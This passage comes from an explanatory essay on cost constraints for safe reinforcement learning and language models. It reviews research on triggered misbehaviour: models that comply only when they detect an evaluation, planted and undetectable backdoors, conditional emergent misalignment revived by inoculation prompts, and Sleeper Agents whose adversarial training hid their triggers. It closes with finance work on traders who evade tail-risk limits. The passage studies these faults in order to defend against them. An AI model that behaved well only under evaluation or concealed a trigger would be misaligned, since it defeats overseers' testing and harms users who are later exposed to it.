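| Beam search with Lagrangian penalty | 50.2% (6.58) | 87.4% (8.63) |
| ARGS with cost model | 81.6% (0.19) | 98.4% (0.01) |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% (6.81) | 100% (10.27) |

A method can have a low average cost even when many of its responses exceed the budget. One alternative to InferenceGuard drew 500 complete responses to each prompt and chose one using a larger Lagrangian penalty. On Alpaca-7B, its average cost was −1.44, lower than InferenceGuard's −1.01, but only 54% of its responses stayed within the budget.

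The theorem guarantees safety with probability one for an optimal policy, but InferenceGuard only searches for such a policy, and about 9% of Alpaca-7B's responses exceeded the budget. A safe continuation may exist without appearing among the samples. The critic can also be wrong, and it accepts any continuation that it estimates has more than a 50% chance of staying within the budget. If the second round of sampling also fails, InferenceGuard continues with an unsafe candidate. Beaver-7B-v3 probably does better because it produces safe continuations more often, so the search rarely fails to find one. The average costs in the results are also negative, which the theorem's assumption rules out, so the experiments may not have met the theorem's conditions.

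A developer could partly close this gap by withholding each response until the search ends and replacing any that exceeds the budget with a fixed refusal. Every response would then stay within the budget if the refusal itself does, but there would be more refusals.

InferenceGuard has an advantage over constraints applied during training because it applies the budget to every prompt the model receives in use, including an attacker's. However, Ji and colleagues have not yet analysed whether their guarantee holds against jailbreaks. The search is also slow, taking 71 seconds per response with Alpaca-7B, compared with 1.1 seconds for the model alone.

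### Two meanings of "zero constraint violation"

Papers on learning theory sometimes promise "zero constraint violation". As with EVO, this usually means that the expected cost stays within the limit throughout learning, not that the cost of each episode does. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) guarantees with high probability that every policy its algorithm runs has zero violation. It defines violation as the amount, if any, by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit.

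Their algorithm starts with a policy that it knows to be safe. Before each episode, it chooses at random between this policy and a new candidate, and follows the chosen one to the end. It sets the probability of choosing the safe policy at

ψ = (u − d)/(u − g),

where d is the limit, g is the safe policy's expected cost and u is a cautious upper estimate of the candidate's expected cost. (If u is below d, the algorithm always runs the candidate.) Suppose the limit is 10, the safe policy costs 2 on average and the estimate for the candidate is 50. Then ψ is 40/48, or 5/6, and the expected cost is at most

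5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 50 = 10.

The violation is therefore zero, even though one episode in six may have an expected cost of 50, five times the limit. An almost-sure limit of 10 would rule out the candidate if any episode had a chance of exceeding it. Li and colleagues also offer a "stepwise" version of the guarantee, but it limits the expected cost of a particular step, so a single episode can exceed that limit too.

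Their guarantee is still useful, because it rules out the cancellation between policies that Müller and colleagues criticised.

### When no policy can promise safety

An almost-sure constraint may be impossible to meet in a random environment. If a gust of wind can push a drone any distance, however improbably, then no policy that flies near a wall can reduce the chance of a collision to zero.

Christiano's model avoids this problem by judging decisions as well as outcomes. A sequence of events counts as a catastrophe only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision on observations it should have been able to handle. A developer could apply the same principle by penalizing the drone for flying close to a wall in strong wind, but not for a collision that only a freak gust could cause. This makes the constraint feasible by weakening it, since people near the wall get a guarantee about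 the drone's decisions but not about collisions. Someone must also decide how strong a gust the drone should be prepared for, which brings back much of the difficulty of choosing ε.

Even a feasible constraint may make the system useless. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that an almost-sure constraint can be too restrictive for some applications. In tests on Beaver-7B-v3, ARGS with the cost model kept 98.4% of responses within the budget but earned almost no reward. Ji and colleagues explain that ARGS mostly gave very short answers to avoid breaking the constraint. A system that must never allow a catastrophe might also spend so much effort guarding against remote dangers that it neglects its task.

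Defenders can reply that better methods recover much of the lost reward. When Sootla and colleagues removed the remaining budget from the double-pendulum agent's state, the agent left much of the budget unused and performed worse. InferenceGuard earned more reward than either model alone, though it needed far more computation. A developer can also reserve the strict limit for irreversible harm. Jiang and colleagues extend their method to several constraints of different types, so a delivery robot could have an almost-sure limit on injuries and an average limit on scraped walls.

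A harder objection to answer is that an almost-sure constraint, like the others, limits only the harm that the cost signal detects. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide InferenceGuard's search and to score the results. A rate of 100% therefore means that the cost model scored every response as within the budget, though a human reviewer might have judged some to be over it.

Searching over many responses can make the cost model's errors more common among the chosen ones. Suppose a trigger makes every response harmful, and the cost model wrongly passes 1% of harmful responses. If a system samples only one response, that response will pass 1% of the time. If it samples 128 complete responses and returns any that passes, it will return a harmful response 72% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

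The remedy is a better measure of harm. An almost-sure constraint is most convincing for harms that are relatively easy to measure, such as a drained battery or a collision. For language models, a developer could check the chosen response with a second model that played no part in the search. If the second model also missed 1% of harmful responses, and its errors were independent of the first model's, the 72% would fall to about 0.7%. The second check would catch much less if both models had learned from the same labels, because they would probably share many errors.

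## The case that the situations tested matter more than the form of the constraint

Developers can measure harm only in the episodes they run. If the delivery robot's test building has no marked floor, even a perfect injury detector will record none of the injuries the robot would cause at one. On this view, which situations developers test matters more than whether they limit the average, the tail or every episode.

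### Identical behaviour, identical verdicts

Two policies act alike in testing if, after any sequence of events that can occur in a test, both choose each possible action with the same probability. They may still differ in any way outside the tests.

The probability of a test episode is the probability of its starting situation multiplied, at each step, by the probabilities of the policy's action and the environment's response. The action probabilities are the same for both policies, and the other factors do not depend on the policy. Each test episode therefore has the same probability under both policies. Since the episode determines its cost, C has the same distribution under both.

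The expected cost, the probability that C exceeds b, CVaR, and whether C stays within b with probability one all depend only on this distribution, so a constraint on any of them accepts both policies or rejects both. The same is true within any single prompt or scenario, so a per-context constraint over the tested contexts cannot distinguish the policies either.

Suppose two policies act identically in every test, but one is careful everywhere and the other does harm whenever it meets a trigger that no test contains. If the careful policy passes, so does the harmful one, even under an almost-sure constraint that allows no cost at all. They also earn equal rewards in testing, so a training method that scores policies only on these episodes gives both the same score.

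The form of the constraint still affects which policy training reaches, and policies that differ in testing may differ elsewhere too.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument for language models. A finite set of tests can at best narrow a model down to a group of policies that behave identically on those tests. The paper focuses mainly on models whose behaviour depends on signs that an evaluation is under way. For such a model, the trigger is the absence of those signs, so p is zero in any test the model can recognise, however many tests the developer adds. To show that this can happen, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to comply whenever a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. The model behaved less consistently when the prompt only implied one. The paper still considers tests useful for revealing violations and measuring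 how a model behaves in the situations they cover.

A trigger can also be possible in testing but too rare to turn up. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a tester who runs a model on m random inputs, sees only the outputs, and tries to estimate the average loss in use. Losses lie between 0 and 1. The trigger has probability p in testing and at least q in use, and it changes the average loss by g. For any method of estimation, the expected error in the worst case is at least

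(qg/4) × (1 − p)^m.

The factor (1 − p)^m is the probability that the sample contains no trigger. When it contains none, a safe model and an unsafe one produce the same test results, so any estimate must be wrong about at least one of them. If p is one in a million, q is 10%, g is 1 and the tester runs 10,000 inputs, the worst-case error is at least 2.5 percentage points. Calculating a CVaR instead of a mean from the same sample does not avoid this error, because the theorem covers every calculation the tester could make.

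These are worst-case results, and Srivastava says they do not imply that typical trained models contain such triggers. Choosing inputs deliberately does not help a tester find a trigger that is an arbitrary pattern, but many real triggers have a meaning that a tester might guess. By contrast, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone who can only query the model.

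Planted triggers can also make agents exceed cost limits in practice. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) produced safe reinforcement learning agents whose average cost mostly stayed within the limit when no trigger was present and exceeded it when one was.

The argument does not apply to constraints that operate while a system is in use, such as InferenceGuard's, because they also cover prompts that nobody tested.

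### Conditional misalignment

A model can acquire a trigger without anyone planting one. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may also give dangerous medical advice or praise Nazis. Other researchers then proposed ways to prevent this, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that after three of these interventions, a model can still misbehave when a cue from the training data is present.

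The interventions were:

- mixing the bad examples with benign ones;
- training on benign examples afterwards;
- inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, and leaves it out afterwards.

The main test was eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. Dubiński and colleagues usually drew 100 answers per question from each of three separately trained models, and used other language models to judge them. They then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the training data.

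#### Mixing in benign examples

In their first experiment, Dubiński and colleagues generated 3,000 fish and seafood recipes that each included a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 ordinary recipes for other dishes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous, so the type of dish perfectly predicted harm in the training data.

With 20% harmful recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question about a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip and 1.4% for a question about a seafood dinner party. None of these questions asks for a recipe, so the misbehaviour had spread beyond cooking but still depended on a mention of something related to the sea. The separation was less clean in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned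 answers to ordinary questions even in the 10% mixture.

A larger experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) that asked the model to format its answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Test and training mixture | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard questions, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | under 0.4% | under 2.1% |
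| Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Mixing in benign data worked very well by the standard test. In the earlier work, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time without a coding cue and 65% with one. Even a small share of benign data nearly eliminated the misbehaviour without the cue, but a good deal of it persisted with the cue at much larger shares. Some misaligned answers remained with the cue even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code.

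The cue did not have to match the training data exactly. Several other coding formats raised the rate, and a note that the user was a professional Python programmer raised it to a lesser extent. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from another developer. When Dubiński and colleagues trained that model on bad security advice instead of code, a request to explain things to a complete beginner acted as the cue.

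They suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies specific to particular contexts. Benign examples from other contexts counteract the general change, but the model can fit them without changing how it behaves when coding.

#### Training on benign examples afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late might try to train it away. Dubiński and colleagues took models already trained on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and it scored about the same on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, as it had before any fine-tuning. But under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on the standard questions.

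The remaining 0.41% is only about ten of 2,400 answers (100 per question from each of three models), and those ten came from two of the eight questions. The rate for the original GPT-4o was zero, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also remained misaligned under the coding prompt after this treatment, so the effect is probably real. But benign training removed far more of the misbehaviour than mixing did.

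#### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting can turn the added instruction into a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The prompt was meant to make the model connect the bad code with that instruction instead of adopting the behaviour generally. After training, harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought misaligned answers back. Across the prompts tested, the rate of misaligned answers reached 31%. The same harmless prompts did not produce misaligned answers in the original GPT-4.1 or in copies trained on secure code.

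Another dataset trained GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format identified as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation almost eliminated this in nine of ten training runs. When those nine models received the inoculation prompt again, they identified as Hitler nearly every time. That prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, but an instruction never to adopt one could also trigger the persona. When training used a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of it triggered the persona. A tester could hardly have predicted either pattern from the meaning of the instructions.

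Explaining in each request why the user wanted the bad examples had a similar effect. Seven copies of GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for teaching. The models were almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but their misalignment rate rose to 7.1% when the questions mentioned preparing class materials. For GPT-4o, that rate was only 0.3%.

#### Partial help from a model's own answers

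The models in these experiments were trained on text they hadn't written. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own outputs, which researchers call on-policy data. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues had models write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained each model either on its own answers or on another model's. They did the same with insecure code meant for teaching. The table shows the share of misaligned answers when the cue from training was present.

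| Model and training task | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |

On-policy data helped in three of the four comparisons but made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B. A finer experiment suggests why the benefit varies. Dubiński and colleagues collected wrong answers from five models and ranked them by how likely the model in training was to have produced them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the cue rose from 0.2% with the most likely answers to 8.7% with the second least likely. Qwen3-32B showed the same trend, so partly on-policy data may not be enough.

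Including a model's written reasoning in the training data also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the cue 3.1% of the time when it trained on answers with reasoning, and 6.3% when the reasoning was removed.

These experiments all used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. They cite related evidence from Anthropic on a model that had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat prompts removed the model's misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

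### The same results in constraint terms

None of these experiments imposed an explicit cost constraint, so they do not show how a model would turn out if training limited its average cost or its CVaR. They do provide measured rates for a model that looks safe in one set of tests and unsafe in another, and those rates can be used to calculate whether the model would satisfy each constraint.

Suppose a misaligned answer has a cost of 1 and any other answer a cost of 0. GPT-4o trained with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt, and this example assumes it gives none without that prompt. The table shows how the results depend on the share of test prompts that carry the cue.

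| Measure | No cue in the tests | Cue in one prompt in 1,000 | Cue in 5% of prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average cost | 0 | 0.022% | 1.1% |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0 | 2.2% | 100% |
| Almost-sure constraint with b = 0 | meets it | fails | fails |
| Average cost of cued prompts | no data | 22.3% | 22.3% |

The same model produces all three columns. Because each answer has a cost of 0 or 1, a chance constraint on misaligned answers gives the same result as the average-cost constraint, and CVaR is the average cost divided by α, capped at 1.

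If the cue appears in one prompt in 1,000, the model easily meets a 1% limit on the average and also meets a CVaR limit of 10%. An almost-sure constraint rules the model out in principle, but only about one answer in 4,500 is misaligned, so many samples would contain no violation.

A per-context constraint that sets a separate 1% limit for cued prompts immediately detects the model's misalignment. The model's misalignment rate on those prompts is 22 times the limit, and ten answers to them would include at least one misaligned answer about 92% of the time. During training, a multiplier for cued prompts would keep rising until the model improved on them, while a single multiplier for the overall average would fall to zero.

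As with the floor marking, this works only if somebody lists the right context. If the developer instead listed all prompts that specify an output format, and only one in 100 of them carried the cue, the average over those prompts would be about 0.2% and the model would pass.

The assumption that all other answers are clean makes the cue look easier to notice than it was. The standard test found a rate of up to 0.4%. If ordinary prompts had a rate of 0.4%, adding the cue to one prompt in 1,000 would raise the average from 0.40% to 0.42%. A developer would probably dismiss the difference as noise.

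Even without an attacker, the cue may also be more common in use than in testing, since programmers routinely ask for answers in a code format. If 20% of a deployed model's prompts contained the cue, and misaligned answers to those prompts were as frequent as in testing, about 4.5% of all its answers would be misaligned.

By the same standard, benign training afterwards did well, since its rate of 0.41% under the coding prompt would meet a per-context limit of 1%. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how harmful the remaining answers are.

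### Putting the trigger into the data

Defenders of careful constraint design can reply that the argument from identical behaviour shows only that coverage comes first. Once the trigger appears in the data, the form of the constraint determines how much triggered harm is allowed. If 5% of test prompts carry the cue, a 1% limit on the average still permits misaligned answers to 20% of them. A CVaR limit of 50% on the worst 1% of answers permits 10%, and a per-context limit of 1% permits 1%. The gap between these limits can be wider when harms differ in size.

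A developer can also tighten an average constraint by adding more triggered episodes. If half the test prompts carried the cue, the 1% limit on the average would permit misaligned answers to at most 2% of those prompts. Adversarial testing does this by searching for inputs that cause harm and adding them to the tests or the training data. Much like the imaginary adversary in the definition of CVaR, the developer is then reweighting episodes, but the developer can also add situations that previously had no weight.

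*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) provides evidence that adding the right context to the training data matters more than adding more safe examples. Mai and Kaczér fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of bad security, legal or medical advice and 1,080 safe examples. In this mixture, descriptions of a legal problem, for instance, appear only with bad answers. Ordinary safe examples cannot break that association because they never pair such a description with a good answer.

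ContextLift copies a sentence describing the user's situation from the fine-tuning data and adds it to a safe example, leaving the good answer unchanged. Half of the safe examples are made this way. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions when a sentence about the user's situation served as a cue.

| Safe examples added | Security | Legal | Medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
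| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Generic | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Generic, with half of them duplicates | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half with a situation from everyday chat | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with a situation from the fine-tuning data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The last four rows use the same number of safe examples, so the improvement comes from the added sentences. Without a cue, the model trained with generic examples looked nearly safe, with rates between 1.9% and 5.6%.

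The everyday situations came from unrelated conversations, yet they produced about three-quarters of the improvement over duplicates that the matching situations did. A developer may therefore not need to guess the exact cue, as long as the safe examples include similar kinds of cues. This weakens the most pessimistic reading of the argument from identical behaviour, that good conduct in tested situations implies nothing about conduct in untested ones.

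The model still gave bad advice in response to more than 90% of direct requests in the area it was trained on. Mai and Kaczér intended this, because a company that offers fine-tuning often cannot tell whether a customer's data is harmful, and the defence should leave the customer's task unchanged. The model would still fail a per-context constraint on requests for legal advice. Mai and Kaczér also warn that the method covers only cues carried by the fine-tuning prompts, so it would miss a trigger in a system prompt or an output format that those prompts never use.

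A trigger has to be found before it can be added to the tests, and finding a rare one by random sampling takes many prompts. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone who has not seen the bad training data would guess the triggers. A developer who knows the data has a better starting point. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Prompts that bring suppressed behaviour back more strongly produce activations closer to those from the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than comparisons of the text alone, so a developer could use it to choose which prompts to test first.

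Other researchers look for planted triggers inside the model, as in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026). In theory, this can avoid the limits of testing the model from outside. Srivastava shows that with a reasonably accurate internal detector, the number of samples a tester needs depends on the detector's accuracy, not on how rare the trigger was in testing. The result assumes that such a detector exists and that the tester has samples from actual use.

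### Sleeper agents and later work

Adversarial training can also make a trigger harder to find. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic paper, described language models that researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. The triggered behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it stopped misbehaving on the testers' inputs but still responded to the real trigger. Developers who add near misses to their data may therefore improve a model's score while making the fault harder to detect.

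Later work found less consistent results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models repeated a hostile phrase whenever a tag marked the prompt as coming from deployment. The researchers then tried to remove this behaviour by fine-tuning on ordinary prompts with either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers. The table shows whether this stopped the triggered behaviour without ruining the model. For the models marked "yes" in the second column, the normal answers used to install the backdoor came from a model that reasoned before answering, and the reasoning was then deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters.

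| Model | Answers based on reasoning | Optimizer | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly stopped | stopped |
| Llama 70B | no | Adam | continued | stopped |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | continued | stopped |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | continued | mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | continued | continued |

In the replication, training based on reasoning made the backdoors less durable, the opposite of the 2024 result, and the most durable backdoor was in a smaller model. The replication concludes that durable backdoors may be harder to create than the original work suggested. Its methods differed in some ways, including the use of models that had already had safety training.

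These experiments also imposed no cost constraint, but they tested how training on untriggered prompts affects triggered ones, which the argument from identical behaviour leaves open. The effect depended on details such as the optimizer, which a constraint on tested costs would not specify. Training on pirate-style answers probably worked because the style spread to all prompts, including those with the tag.

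The pirate result was also reversible, because the hostile phrase returned when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some other runs, the phrase disappeared early in fine-tuning on helpful answers and came back as the same training continued. A developer who knew the trigger and tested a pirate-trained model on it could have found no violations, and the model would have met even a per-context constraint on triggered prompts. That result would apply only to the model as tested, so anyone who fine-tuned it further would need to repeat the triggered tests.

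## Whether tail constraints hold an agent that gains from rare large losses

A trader who buys and sells options can choose how large a loss to risk and under what conditions it will happen. Finance researchers have therefore studied agents that deliberately move their losses into rare events. Here an episode is one investment period, cost is the money lost, and a gain is a negative cost. Banks use both of the tail measures discussed so far. From 1998 regulators let large banks use VaR to set their capital reserves, and in 2012–13 the Basel Committee, which drafts international banking standards, endorsed expected shortfall, finance's name for CVaR.

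### Larger losses under a VaR limit

Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, considered a risk-averse investor, for whom doubling a loss more than doubles the harm. The investor maximises expected utility (average satisfaction with final wealth) and must keep final wealth above a floor in all but a share ε of outcomes.

In a small example, an investor starts with 100 and has utility equal to the logarithm of final wealth. The market can end in one of three states, and the investor decides how much wealth to hold in each. Wealth in a crash is expensive relative to its probability, because most people want money then. Without a constraint, the investor's best plan is to hold in each state 100 divided by the ratio of that state's price to its probability. The constraint requires a 99% probability of having at least 90.

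| State | Probability | Price ÷ probability | Wealth, no constraint | Wealth, VaR constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 90% | 0.9 | 111.1 | 107.3 |
| Middling | 9% | 1.5 | 66.7 | 90.0 |
| Worst | 1% | 5.5 | 18.2 | 17.6 |

To comply, the investor raises wealth in the middling state to 90, which costs 3.15. The constraint doesn't require doing the same for the worst state, which would cost another 3.95 even though that state is only a ninth as likely. The investor covers the 3.15 by giving up some wealth in the other two states, which makes the worst outcome slightly worse.

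Basak and Shapiro prove this for risk-averse investors in general. These investors leave exactly the worst share ε of outcomes uninsured, whatever their preferences and starting wealth, because those outcomes are the most expensive to insure. In the paper's numerical examples, losses in the uninsured outcomes were only 1% to 10% larger than an unconstrained investor's. The constraint can also encourage risk-taking before the final outcome. An investor whose wealth is close to falling into the uninsured region may buy more stock than an unconstrained investor would, hoping to get back to the floor.

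Basak and Shapiro propose instead limiting the market price of all losses below the floor. Under this limit, losses in the worst outcomes are smaller than with no constraint. For the logarithmic investor over three months, with ε at 5% and the price of losses limited to 1% of starting wealth, losses in the worst outcomes were almost twice as large under the VaR constraint as under the price limit.

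### An agent to whom further losses matter less and less

A risk-averse investor still wants to avoid disasters. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, asked what happens when the agent does not. They used S-shaped utility, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed to describe how people respond to gains and losses. For gains the curve flattens as in ordinary risk aversion, but for losses it flattens too, so each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. If a trader feels the square root of a loss, for example, a loss 100 times as large hurts only 10 times as much. The theorem covers any utility u that, for large enough losses x, satisfies

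u(−x) > −c x^η, for some c > 0 and some η between 0 and 1.

Such a trader can be rational, because a trader has limited liability and somebody else bears any loss beyond a certain point. Brigo told Risk.net in *The danger of ignoring trader behaviour in risk management* that after the trader has lost his job and reputation, "whichever bigger loss the bank takes doesn't really matter that much to him". A company's shareholders are in a similar position, since they can lose only what they invested.

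### A payoff with two levels

The proof of the theorem uses a very simple bet. The trader gains G in all but a share p of outcomes and loses K in the rest, where p is smaller than α. The worst share α of outcomes then contains all of the losses and some of the gains, and its average loss is

[pK − (α − p)G] / α.

An expected-shortfall limit of L therefore allows a loss of

K = [αL + (α − p)G] / p.

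If G is zero, the permitted loss is αL/p, the same as the highest triggered cost under a CVaR constraint. With a limit of 100 on the worst 1%, the constraint allows a loss of 10,000 at a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a loss of 1,000,000 at 1 in a million. The table compares these bets.

| Probability | Loss | Average of worst 1% | Average loss | Average of √loss | Average of loss² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
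| 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

The three bets count equally under the constraint, as they would for a trader who minded losses in proportion to their size. If a trader's discomfort instead grows with the square root of the loss, the bet that risks a million causes a tenth as much expected discomfort as the bet that risks 10,000. For any fixed gain G, this trader's expected discomfort approaches zero as p approaches zero, although the possible loss grows without limit.

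### Who pays for the gain

So far the bet contains a loss and no reason to accept it. The reason comes from the buyers on the other side, who pay to be protected against rare disasters. Let m be the price they pay for each unit of average loss. The trader can fund the gain entirely from this income if G(1 − mp) = mpK. Substituting the permitted K gives

G = mαL / (1 − mα).

With α at 1% and L at 100, the trader can gain 100 when m is 50, 900 when m is 90 and 9,900 when m is 99. When m reaches 100, which is 1/α, the gain has no limit. Raising G improves ordinary outcomes, which offset more of the loss in the shortfall calculation, so the trader can take on the risk of a larger disaster.

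Armstrong and Brigo assume that m grows without bound as the event becomes rarer. The trader can then fund any gain, while the discomfort from the loss shrinks to zero. This gives their theorem that the trader's expected utility can approach the upper limit of the utility function with or without the expected-shortfall constraint. A VaR constraint is weaker than an expected-shortfall constraint at the same α, so it fails as well.

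The theorem makes several assumptions about the market:

- It is complete, so the trader can buy or sell any payoff that depends on the outcome, at a fixed price and in any quantity.
- Events of every small probability exist.
- The ratio of price to probability has no upper bound.
- Nobody stops the trader from promising to pay an unlimited loss.

The Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices, meets these conditions whenever the expected return on stocks differs from the risk-free rate. But the ratio can grow very slowly. Suppose the market has a Sharpe ratio (expected excess return divided by volatility) of 0.4, the value in Basak and Shapiro's examples, and the period is one year. Then m is about 4.5 for an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and 6.7 for one in a million, so the trader could gain about 4.7 or 7.2. Reaching 100 would take an event rarer than one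 in 10²². Rarity does help this trader evade a limit on the worst 1%, but the unlimited gain depends on events that would never happen and losses that nobody could pay.

Armstrong and Brigo acknowledge that complete markets are an idealisation, and expect that in real markets the "infinitely bad" outcomes would be only very bad. They argue that risk managers who rely on expected shortfall should explain which features of real markets make it effective.

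### From expected shortfall to other coherent measures

Three years later, Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, dropped the assumption of a complete market and moved from expected shortfall to the wider family of coherent risk measures. These measures satisfy several conditions. One is that the measured risk of two combined positions never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Another, positive homogeneity, is that doubling a position doubles its measured risk.

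The failure comes from positive homogeneity, which means that scaling up a position scales its measured risk by the same factor. Armstrong and Brigo define a ρ-arbitrage, for a risk measure ρ, as a position with a price of zero or less, a measured risk of zero or less, and some chance of a profit. If the market offers one, a trader can add any multiple of it to any portfolio without raising the cost or the measured risk. They prove that a limit on a coherent measure, whatever its size, fails to restrain a trader with limited liability if and only if such a position exists.

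In a complete market, a position of this kind exists for expected shortfall exactly when some event has a price at least 1/α times its probability. The two-level payoff also lost its limit at m = 1/α, which is the highest weight that CVaR's imaginary adversary may give an episode. If every event's price is below 1/α times its probability, the constraint does restrain the trader.

Whether a tail constraint holds depends largely on whether the trader can change the shape of the tail. If all returns follow a normal distribution, the trader can change the size of a portfolio but not the shape of its loss distribution. An expected-shortfall limit on the worst 1% then fails only if the Sharpe ratio is at least 2.665, which Armstrong and Brigo consider unrealistic for periods of a year or less. *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) likewise finds that a risk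 limit can become ineffective when the Sharpe ratio is too high.

Options let a trader shape the tail, so Armstrong and Brigo ran a test with real option prices. They used buying and selling prices from five days in February 2014 for S&P 500 options that expired on the same date in March. For each day, they looked for the smallest tail fraction α at which a portfolio could have no expected shortfall, cost nothing and still offer a profit. Under a common model of changing volatility, fitted to past returns, this α ranged from below 0.01% to 0.39%. Under a second model, fitted to the option prices, it was below 0.01% every day. A limit on expected shortfall in the worst 1% of outcomes would have failed on all five days under either model.

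The exact values are uncertain. On one day, two runs of the same calculation gave 0.29% and less than 0.01%. They also depend heavily on which probabilities the risk manager believes. The argument assumes that the trader can enlarge the position without moving prices, but the test included the gap between buying and selling prices, so the failure does not require a frictionless market.

### A limit that becomes stricter as losses grow

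A constraint based on a concave utility function does restrain the trader. Such a function gives large losses more than proportional weight, like the convex costs that defenders of average constraints recommend. In the table of bets, the average squared loss rises from 100 to 1,000,000 as the loss becomes rarer, so any fixed limit on that average eventually rules out the bet.

The limit also restricts the income from selling disasters. Let q be the ratio of price to probability in each outcome. The trader's income is the average of q times the loss, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

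√(E[q²] × E[loss²]).

In the Black–Scholes example with a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, E[q²] is about 1.17. If the risk manager limits the average squared loss to 10,000, the trader can raise at most about 108, however the losses are arranged. Armstrong and Brigo prove a general version for any power of the loss above 1, provided that a corresponding average of q is finite, as it always is in the Black–Scholes model. They also show that if the manager relies on expected shortfall alone, any sequence of portfolios that gives the trader unlimited utility becomes bad without limit by the manager's measure. In their 2020 paper, they find that in markets with a finite number of assets and no trading costs, limits of this kind fail only if the market offers a profit with no risk of loss.

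Basak and Shapiro's alternative limits the market price of losses. It would probably restrain this trader too, because the trader collects that price by selling the losses, but Basak and Shapiro analysed it only for risk-averse investors.

### Limits that apply throughout trading

All of these constraints apply only to the final outcome. In practice, banks check a trader's positions at least daily. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) therefore studies a dynamic constraint, which applies at every moment. The risk manager estimates the loss over a short window, assuming the trader keeps the same amount invested, and requires the VaR or expected shortfall of that loss to stay within a limit R.

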